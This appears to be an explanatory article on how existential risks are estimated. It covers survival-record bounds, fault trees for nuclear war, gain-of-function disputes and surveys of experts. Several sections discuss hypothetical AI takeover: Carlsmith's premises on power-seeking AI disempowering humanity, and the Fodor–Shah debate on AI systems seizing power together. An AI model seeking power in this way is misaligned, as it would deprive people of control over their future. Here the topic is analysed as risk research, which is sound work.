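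Another version of the argument, associated with the physicist Brandon Carter and with John Leslie, uses people instead of years. According to this version, a person chosen at random from everyone who will ever live is unlikely to be among the earliest, so the total number of people is probably not vastly greater than the number born so far. Some critics reply that a person is more likely to exist if there will be many people, and that this cancels the effect. Depending on the version and the assumptions, authors have drawn conclusions as different as Gott's and a 20% risk of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues grade the doomsday argument very low on everything except ease of use, but accept that it may help people choose a prior.

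### Disasters that leave no observers

All these methods rely on a record of the past that cannot include any disaster that would have prevented humans from existing, however likely it was. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow. For example, if humans could evolve only after ten million years without a major asteroid impact, every human astronomer would find such a period in the past, even on a planet where impacts were normally frequent.

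The survival bound could be biased because only survivors can calculate it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In their simplest model, this ability is equally likely to appear in any year, and the bias is small. Even if the ability almost never appears, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

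This is because a species at high risk has little time to develop science. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and science takes a million years to appear on average. Almost every such species dies out first, and the few that develop science do so early, typically after about a thousand years. Their scientists would therefore look back on a much shorter past than ours do.

The bound fails if science can appear only after a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, because every species that developed it would have a long record of survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because cultural development depends so much on chance. They point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This makes a fixed period doubtful, though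 it doesn't show that science could have come much sooner. The extinction rates of other mammals are a better check, since our existence doesn't depend on whether some unrelated species survived.

For particular hazards, near-misses can provide some of the information missing from the historical record. The risk analyst Gordon Woo, whose proposal Beard and colleagues discuss, argues that analysts should study how past events might have turned out as well as how they did, because very rare disasters are likely to be underrepresented in any historical record.

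### Disputed records and changing risks

Even where a record exists, experts may read it differently. One study cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimates that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years, while a more recent one estimates once every 17,000 years. The second rate is about 65 times the first and five times the bound of 1 in 87,000. If that rate and the bound are both right, most such eruptions can't be fatal to humanity. Archaeology supports this, since people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago. Researchers still dispute whether the human population as a whole shrank sharply.

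The influenza record has similar problems. Historians disagree about which early outbreaks were true pandemics, so *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence* uses three timelines, with strict, moderate and relaxed criteria. The data better supported a model in which the chance of a new pandemic depends on the time since the last one. If that is right, a constant yearly rate is the wrong model for influenza, even before considering how the world has changed.

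Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, criticized earlier analysts for arguing that the most extreme natural pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none, and that they therefore deserve less attention than artificial ones. He argued that this reasoning neglects selection bias in the historical record and changes in the underlying risk over time. His argument makes the probability of a very large natural pandemic more uncertain, but does not show that it is high.

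The survival bound still implies that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the extinction risk from natural disease at least 14 times for it to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, or 870 times if one accepts the tightest bound. Anyone who claims a risk that high therefore has to explain what changed.

### Which risks have a usable record

Past events are most useful for estimating the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, so even if every such impact caused human extinction, they would add less than 1 in 50,000 to the risk of extinction per century. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how deadly an event would be. For naturally arising pandemics, the record limits how high the risk to early humans could plausibly have been, but analysts have to judge separately how far travel,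 crowding and medicine have changed that risk.

Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. By the same calculation, if the yearly risk of extinction were about 1 in 35, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%, so the record is only weak evidence against even a risk that high. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the historical record is too short to distinguish this from a risk a thousand times as high.

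Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of those odds would put the extinction risk for that year at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative bound on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. They acknowledge that this part of their case is far more speculative.

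Engineered pandemics and unaligned AI have no comparable history. If Ord's estimate of total existential risk, 1 in 6 per century, had applied throughout the past 200,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving would have been less than 1 in 10^150. Humanity's survival doesn't refute his estimate, because natural hazards and naturally arising pandemics, for which the past is most informative, make up only about 0.1% of the sum of his figures.

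## Estimating by multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Even when a catastrophe has no precedent, some of the events that could lead to it may have happened, such as international crises, false alarms and laboratory infections. An analyst can divide the route to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the results. Others can then check the reasoning at each step. However, the later steps usually have no track record, and the answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about them.

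### Chains and fault trees

The probability that three events all happen is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have occurred.

Suppose a country's radar has a 10% chance each year of showing a missile attack that isn't happening, and its satellites have a 5% chance. If either sensor gives a false alarm, there is a 10% chance that the officers on duty miss the error, and if they miss it, a 2% chance that the leader orders a launch. Engineers draw such a system as a fault tree, which starts from the final failure and branches back to its possible causes. Here the two false alarms are joined by an OR gate, since either is enough. An AND gate then joins a false alarm, the officers' mistake and the leader's order, since a launch requires all three.

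- **OR gate** (at least one sensor gives a false alarm): 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%
- **AND gate** (false alarm, missed error and launch order): 14.5% × 10% × 2% = 0.029%, or about 1 in 3,400 a year

The first line is correct only if the two sensors fail independently, and the second only if 2% is the chance of a launch order when the officers have missed the error. Officers may make most of their mistakes during crises, when leaders are also more likely to believe that an attack has begun. If this raises the figure to 10%, the yearly risk is five times as high, about 1 in 700. Analysts who judge each step separately will underestimate the risk whenever one condition makes several steps more likely.

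A Bayesian network deals with this problem by including the shared condition. In the example, "crisis" would become a variable with arrows to the officers and the leader, and each would have one probability for crises and another for calm periods. According to Beard and colleagues, engineers can convert any fault tree into such a network, but the network needs more numbers, and priors again matter a lot when evidence is sparse. When they wrote in 2020, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

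### Nuclear war by crisis and by mistake

In 2008 the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out the four steps in his estimate and the values he used.

| Step | Hellman's value |
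|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start a crisis | 0.06 a year |
| The event grows into a major crisis | 0.33 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Its use escalates to full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| **Product** | **0.0002 to 0.005 a year** |

The result is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year. At a constant rate, that is 2% to 39% over a century, a range that includes Ord's 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Hellman compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He considered his range a lower bound because it covered only one way for deterrence to fail.

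The first two values come from three events in fifty years: the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman should have used ranges here too, since there could easily have been one such event or five. The last two steps have never happened, and the whole 25-fold spread in the result comes from guesses about them. Beard and colleagues add that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist".

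Hellman's model also assumes the same risk every year. But in a later chapter, he judged that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over 66 years of nuclear deterrence, which would make it about eighty times as dangerous as an average month. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and once a year after it. With one bullet in six chambers, those rates amount to about 1.2% and 17% a year. Even the lower rate is more than twice the top of his 2008 range, although the two estimates may not cover the same routes to war.

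*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for cases in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The tree follows the American warning procedure. A signal from one type of sensor prompts a conference of operators, and confirmation from a second type prompts another conference to assess the threat. If confidence is high, the president is briefed in a third conference and decides whether to launch. The tree uses OR gates to include both ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks that resemble an enemy strike, and to cover periods of both calm and crisis.

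American records cover the early steps. Each year from 1977 to 1983 had between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms, and either none or two reached the second stage. For later steps with no recorded cases, such as a decision to launch, Barrett and colleagues used a Bayesian formula. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the number of times the step could have happened and didn't. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so ten serious alarms without a launch would give 1 in 12, or about 8%. The formula therefore gives a high probability whenever the record is short. Barrett and colleagues also found that cutting the rate of false alarms lowered the estimated risk less than they might have expected, because fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officials handle them safely.

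They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from their assumed ranges. The median risk of a mistaken launch was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the interval ran from 0.001% to 5%. The historical record makes only the top of the range seem doubtful, because the chance of going forty years without a mistaken launch is about 70% at a risk of 0.9% a year and about 5% at 7%.

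Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values, and used the model mainly to compare precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Errors in the inputs matter less to this kind of comparison because both estimates share most of their inputs.

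The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues covers every route to nuclear war that they could identify, 14 scenarios in all. It adds two main branches:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance that one provokes a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that one provokes a launch)

They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they did not calculate a total. They wrote that doing so would take "considerable guesswork" and that the answer would probably be badly mistaken. An analyst would have to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree even about the best-known ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused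 to allow the launch. In others, the submarine was never close to firing. Depending on which account an analyst accepts, the estimated probability for that incident could be substantial or almost zero.

### The dispute over laboratory escapes

People who accept the same model can disagree far more widely than this. Gain-of-function experiments alter a pathogen to give it new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that such work on influenza would cause a pandemic, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier. According to Beard and colleagues, both calculations multiplied the chance that someone catches the virus in the laboratory by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

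Both sides used the same formula, so the whole gap came from their values for those two steps. If each step contributed equally, their values for each differed by a factor of more than 3,000. A central question is how well past accidents indicate the risk at modern laboratories. Fouchier argued that anyone using historical biosecurity data must allow for rising safety standards, which lowers the estimate. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even on optimistic assumptions, a moderately sized research programme would pose substantial risks to human life.

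The dispute had practical consequences. The US health department paused new funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors considered creating potential pandemic pathogens unjustified unless an objective, quantitative comparison of risks and benefits proved otherwise. But such a comparison is useless while the risk estimates differ this much. Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which could justify a ban. A risk ten million times smaller corresponds to one expected death every 10,000 years, which would hardly justify any action.

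### Carlsmith's six premises

With AI, even the early steps have little or no precedent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

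| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
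| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Faster progress in AI could not explain the whole increase under the original calculation, because raising the first premise to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%. He had always described the number as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

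Carlsmith also warned that the result might depend on how many premises he used. People are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra one tends to lower the product. He credits the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with naming this error the "multiple stage fallacy". To test for it, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because he already knew the first answer, was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

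A calculation shows how large the effect could be. The six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%, meaning that six premises at 61% each would give the same product. If someone tended to answer 61% however finely the argument was divided, the result would change as follows:

- **3 premises:** 0.61³ ≈ 23%
- **6 premises:** 0.61⁶ ≈ 5%
- **12 premises:** 0.61¹² ≈ 0.3%

A consistent person would avoid this by giving higher probabilities to smaller steps. For example, someone who splits a 40% premise into two equally likely steps should give each about 63%. Few people can be sure they adjust this precisely. The bias can also work in the other direction. If an author lists many things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same reluctance makes survival look unlikely. Carlsmith notes that using very few premises doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide how many separate things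 have to happen.

His other two warnings suggest that the product is too low. One is that people struggle to fully imagine the earlier premises being true. A world that has already failed to make AI safe, and has deployed it anyway, may be worse at containing the damage than the world we know. If premises 4 and 5 should be 80% and 60% for this reason, the product rises to 9.5%. The other is that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone without strong incentives built such systems out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

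He also had two doubts that point the other way. The first was that the argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought detailed visions of the future were usually wrong. The second was that his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI, so his result and Ord's 10% count as much less than two independent estimates.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks several routes from AI to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment into steps, but gives no probability for any route. Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplying factors such as capability and autonomy in a single formula because these matter differently on each route. For example, a person can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy, and people could lose control gradually without a sudden disaster. They require a separate argument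 for each step, including why people could not intervene or recover. This helps locate the gaps in a scenario, but a funder who must compare AI with pandemics would still need a probability from another source.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Careful estimates of every step don't protect an analyst who has used the wrong theory, omitted a route or made an arithmetical mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

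P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe will happen if it is. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The report's figure of one in a billion can be taken at face value only if that term is negligible. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the catastrophe would have to be much less likely than one in a million even if the argument failed.

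A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Another found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many were rounding or copying mistakes.

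Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics, but their model omitted a reaction, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error that occurred when two pieces of software used different units.

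The supernova argument for the safety of the Brookhaven collider, which Kent criticised, had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the claimed limit on the risk of 2 in a billion a year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected limit was lower, below one in a trillion a year, so this flaw had not hidden a danger, but the new limit also depends on an argument that could be wrong.

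Nearly any doubt about an estimate of one in a billion raises the figure, because the true risk could be much higher but only negligibly lower. With an estimate of 10%, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Independent arguments can shrink the remaining doubt, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that no argument could ever pass such a test. For example, physicists first argued that any black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would evaporate. They then showed that if black holes were stable and could grow fast enough to threaten Earth, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

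The weak point of the correction is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. Their figure of one in a million is therefore an illustration, and other values could make the result many times higher or lower.

For larger estimates such as Carlsmith's, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference. But the chance of a flaw may be much higher in an argument about unprecedented technology. Suppose there is an even chance that Carlsmith's premises are the wrong way to analyse the problem. If the risk in that case is 1%, the corrected estimate falls from 5% to about 3%, and if it is 20%, the estimate rises to about 13%.

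Ord's table in *The Precipice* puts the risk from stellar explosions at one in a billion. Unless he had already allowed for mistakes in the astronomy, his earlier argument about such mistakes applies to this estimate. If the estimate were a thousand times higher, it would equal his estimate for asteroids, and his total for all risks would still be 1 in 6.

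## Asking individuals and surveying experts

The calculations described so far all depend partly on someone's judgement, such as how deadly an asteroid impact would be or how likely a leader is to believe a false alarm. Many of the best-known estimates involve no such calculation. One person considers the whole question and names a probability, or an organiser surveys a group and reports the average or median answer.

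### Rees, Leslie and Ord

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. His book describes many dangers, from engineered viruses to physics experiments, but the odds are his overall impression, so readers can't retrace how he reached them. The figure doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction, because it also includes the chance that civilisation collapses but some people survive.

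In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30%. The book reviews the hazards but also defends the doomsday argument, which raises the estimated risk above what the hazards alone would suggest. A reader who rejects that argument should lower the figure but can't tell by how much.

Ord warned in *The Precipice* that his numbers "aren't simply an encapsulation of the information and argumentation" in his chapters. They also rest on knowledge that "goes beyond what can be distilled into a few pages". For AI, though, he showed roughly how he reached 1 in 10. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. He then argued that nobody should be shocked if such systems took control of the future, since it would be hard to give them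 human values. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the figure as a product:

50% (AI more intelligent than humanity this century) × 20% (humanity then loses control of its future) = 10%

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's AI figure relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers. This is true of the first factor, his 50% chance that machines will surpass people by 2120. The survey is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in a series run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents on average gave an even chance by 2061, which alone would justify a figure above 50%. But some respondents were asked instead about automating every occupation, and they gave an even chance by 2138, which would justify a lower figure. Ord mentions the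 discrepancy in a note, and his 50% falls between the figures the two answers would justify.

The 20% is Ord's own estimate. The same survey asked how good or bad the long-run effect of such AI would be, and the median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. If Ord had taken both factors from the survey, he would have got about 2.5%, a quarter of his figure. This comparison is rough because "extremely bad" and "existential catastrophe" may not mean the same thing. Greater confidence that such AI will arrive this century could at most double Ord's estimate, while replacing his 20% with 1% would divide it by twenty.

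### Objections to Ord's largest figures

James Fodor reached his much lower numbers by dividing each catastrophe into steps and multiplying.

| Engineered pandemic | Chance | Unaligned AI | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is possible | 1% | AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives this century | 50% |
| Making it becomes feasible this century | 10% | It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% |
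| Someone produces and releases it | 20% | It has a reason to do so | 10% |
| Public-health measures fail in all major countries | 10% | It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% | | |
| **Product** | **0.0002%** | **Product** | **0.05%** |

Fodor's figure for the first pandemic step is low because a pathogen would have to kill so many people. If about 7,000 survivors could continue the species, a pandemic would need to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or indirectly. The deadliest readily transmissible disease Fodor knew of, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. He also expects trade-offs, since a change that helps a virus spread may make it less lethal. Ord described Ron Fouchier's experiment with H5N1 influenza shortly after giving the virus's estimated death rate in people as 60%,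 but Fodor points out that none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died during the experiment.

Anyone who built such a pathogen would have to test it on many people without attracting attention, and few groups want to kill everyone. Fodor adds that as biotechnology spreads, far more people will use it to prevent disease than to cause it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a pandemic could kill everyone. They are weaker objections to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. Fodor's steps may also be less independent than he assumes when he multiplies their probabilities, because a pathogen that defeated public-health measures everywhere would probably be harder to treat too.

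On AI, Fodor denies that intelligence alone brings power. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who rose to control a substantial part of the world. Fodor replies that they did it by taking over existing organisations and winning followers, which he thinks would be hard for a machine without a body. He also argues that Ord assumes an AI that maximises a fixed reward, whereas people often settle for a good enough outcome. He adds that if an AI's aims can change, its rule over humanity might not be permanent.

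The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with his own values for Fodor's four steps: 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%. Their product is about 1.2%. But he objected that the steps describe a single AI system taking over, whereas he expected many systems to exist at once. He therefore merged the middle two steps into a 10% chance that a large fraction of the world's AI systems would want power and manage to seize it together, which raised his estimate almost sevenfold, to about 8%.

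Part of Fodor's case is also out of date. In 2020 he saw little reason to think that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, could go beyond narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. Shah disagreed then, and in March 2023 he added that ChatGPT had proved that it could.

Fodor first judged each step in words and then converted "unlikely" to 10%. If he had used 20% instead, both his results would be eight times as high. He defends the exercise by arguing that readers can at least see his reasoning, whereas Ord never explains his numbers in a book of more than 400 pages. That complaint is fair for Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics but somewhat unfair for his estimate of the risk from AI.

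Four volunteers spent seven weeks on a critique of Ord's sixth chapter, which contains his table, and were more sympathetic. They praised his mathematics for combining risks and his treatment of risk factors, but worried most about his reliance on intuition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that specialists often predict political and economic events less accurately than simple rules do. Some people forecast much better than others, but the volunteers saw no sign that Ord had a record of forecasting well or had consulted people who did.

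The volunteers also questioned Ord's rule of dividing money in proportion to risk, which he extended to cases where nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. They thought that engineered pandemics, whose biology scientists understand fairly well, might be easier to reduce than the risk from AI. They traced the rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had stated it only as a conjecture. Because the numbers are so uncertain, they suggested putting more money into food, water and other systems that would help survivors of any disaster. They disagreed about whether rough probabilities were better than none.

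In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*, but he did not publish a new table of estimates.

### The Oxford conference survey of 2008

Asking many people is an obvious remedy for the quirks of one. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire among the participants. It asked for the chance that each of several dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. These were the median answers:

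| Source | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
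| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| *All causes* | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, and counting those blanks as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also expected familiar biases, since people tend to give a higher total when a risk has been broken into parts for them, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind.

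The rows need not add up exactly to the total, because each is the median of a separate set of answers and the table counts nuclear wars twice, once on their own and once among all wars. Even with this double counting, the eight extinction figures add up to 17.6%, less than the 19% for all causes, so the respondents as a group apparently assigned a small probability to dangers that were not on the list.

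People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take them seriously, and their answers also reflect what worried the field at the time. In 2008, attendees rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally probable causes of extinction, above all others. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a miscellaneous category, which he gave 2%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

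AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group: researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

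The 2016 and 2022 medians come from a question in which people divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also mentions a survey by other researchers in which a similar question produced a median of 2%. The later medians in the table come from a direct question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers, and a journalist could report either number as what researchers think.

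In 2023, AI Impacts put other versions of this question to other respondents. One version asked about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes caused by AI advances, so their probability can't be higher than in the general question, yet the median was 10%, twice as high. Another version, introduced in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), added a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5%, the same as with no limit. A twofold difference between two medians may come from the wording alone, perhaps because naming loss of control makes the danger easier to imagine.

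AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The article gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question.

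The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few change their minds. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The spread matters more than either average. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

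Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have answered. About 760 people, or 4% of everyone invited, gave a risk of at least 10%. Some people declined because of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

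Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Similar medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are some evidence that the results are not due to chance, especially as AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023. But if worried researchers are always more likely to reply, repeating the survey will repeat the bias. The sample may also be skewed toward less worried researchers, since according to Portfolio it probably under-represents those at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

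Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

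AI researchers may also not be experts in forecasting. They are trained to build AI systems, and Fodor knew of nothing in that training about extrapolating technological trends or studying past technological change. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. AI Impacts itself cautions that even experts may be wrong about an unprecedented risk.

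### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

People who work on AI safety give much higher risk estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a Centre for Effective Altruism summit on existential security estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment and agreed to publish their answers. Different groups of researchers had run similar surveys in 2020 and 2021, and the audience at a Harvard event was later asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question.

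| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% | 18% |
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 (75 people) | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline | 10% | 23% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 (44 people) | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their users intended | 30% | 40% |
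| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Differences in the wording of the questions don't explain the pattern. The summit question had a deadline, which should have lowered the answers, though it also covered causes other than AI. The 2021 survey left out deliberate misuse of AI, which the 2020 survey included, yet its median was three times as high.

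These two surveys went to many of the same organisations, but they differed in how many respondents came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley known for its pessimism about AI. Its staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the 2021 survey and 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. In 2021 they gave a mean of 80%. Excluding them and the people who named no employer lowers that survey's mean from 40% to 28%. The design of the form may also have affected the results. The 2020 survey offered a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The 2021 survey asked respondents for a number.

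The organisers of the 2026 summit described the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" and acknowledged that the group probably leans towards people already convinced of the danger. One critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Some attendees put the probability of extinction below 10% and gave most of their probability to a loss of human control that might not be bad.

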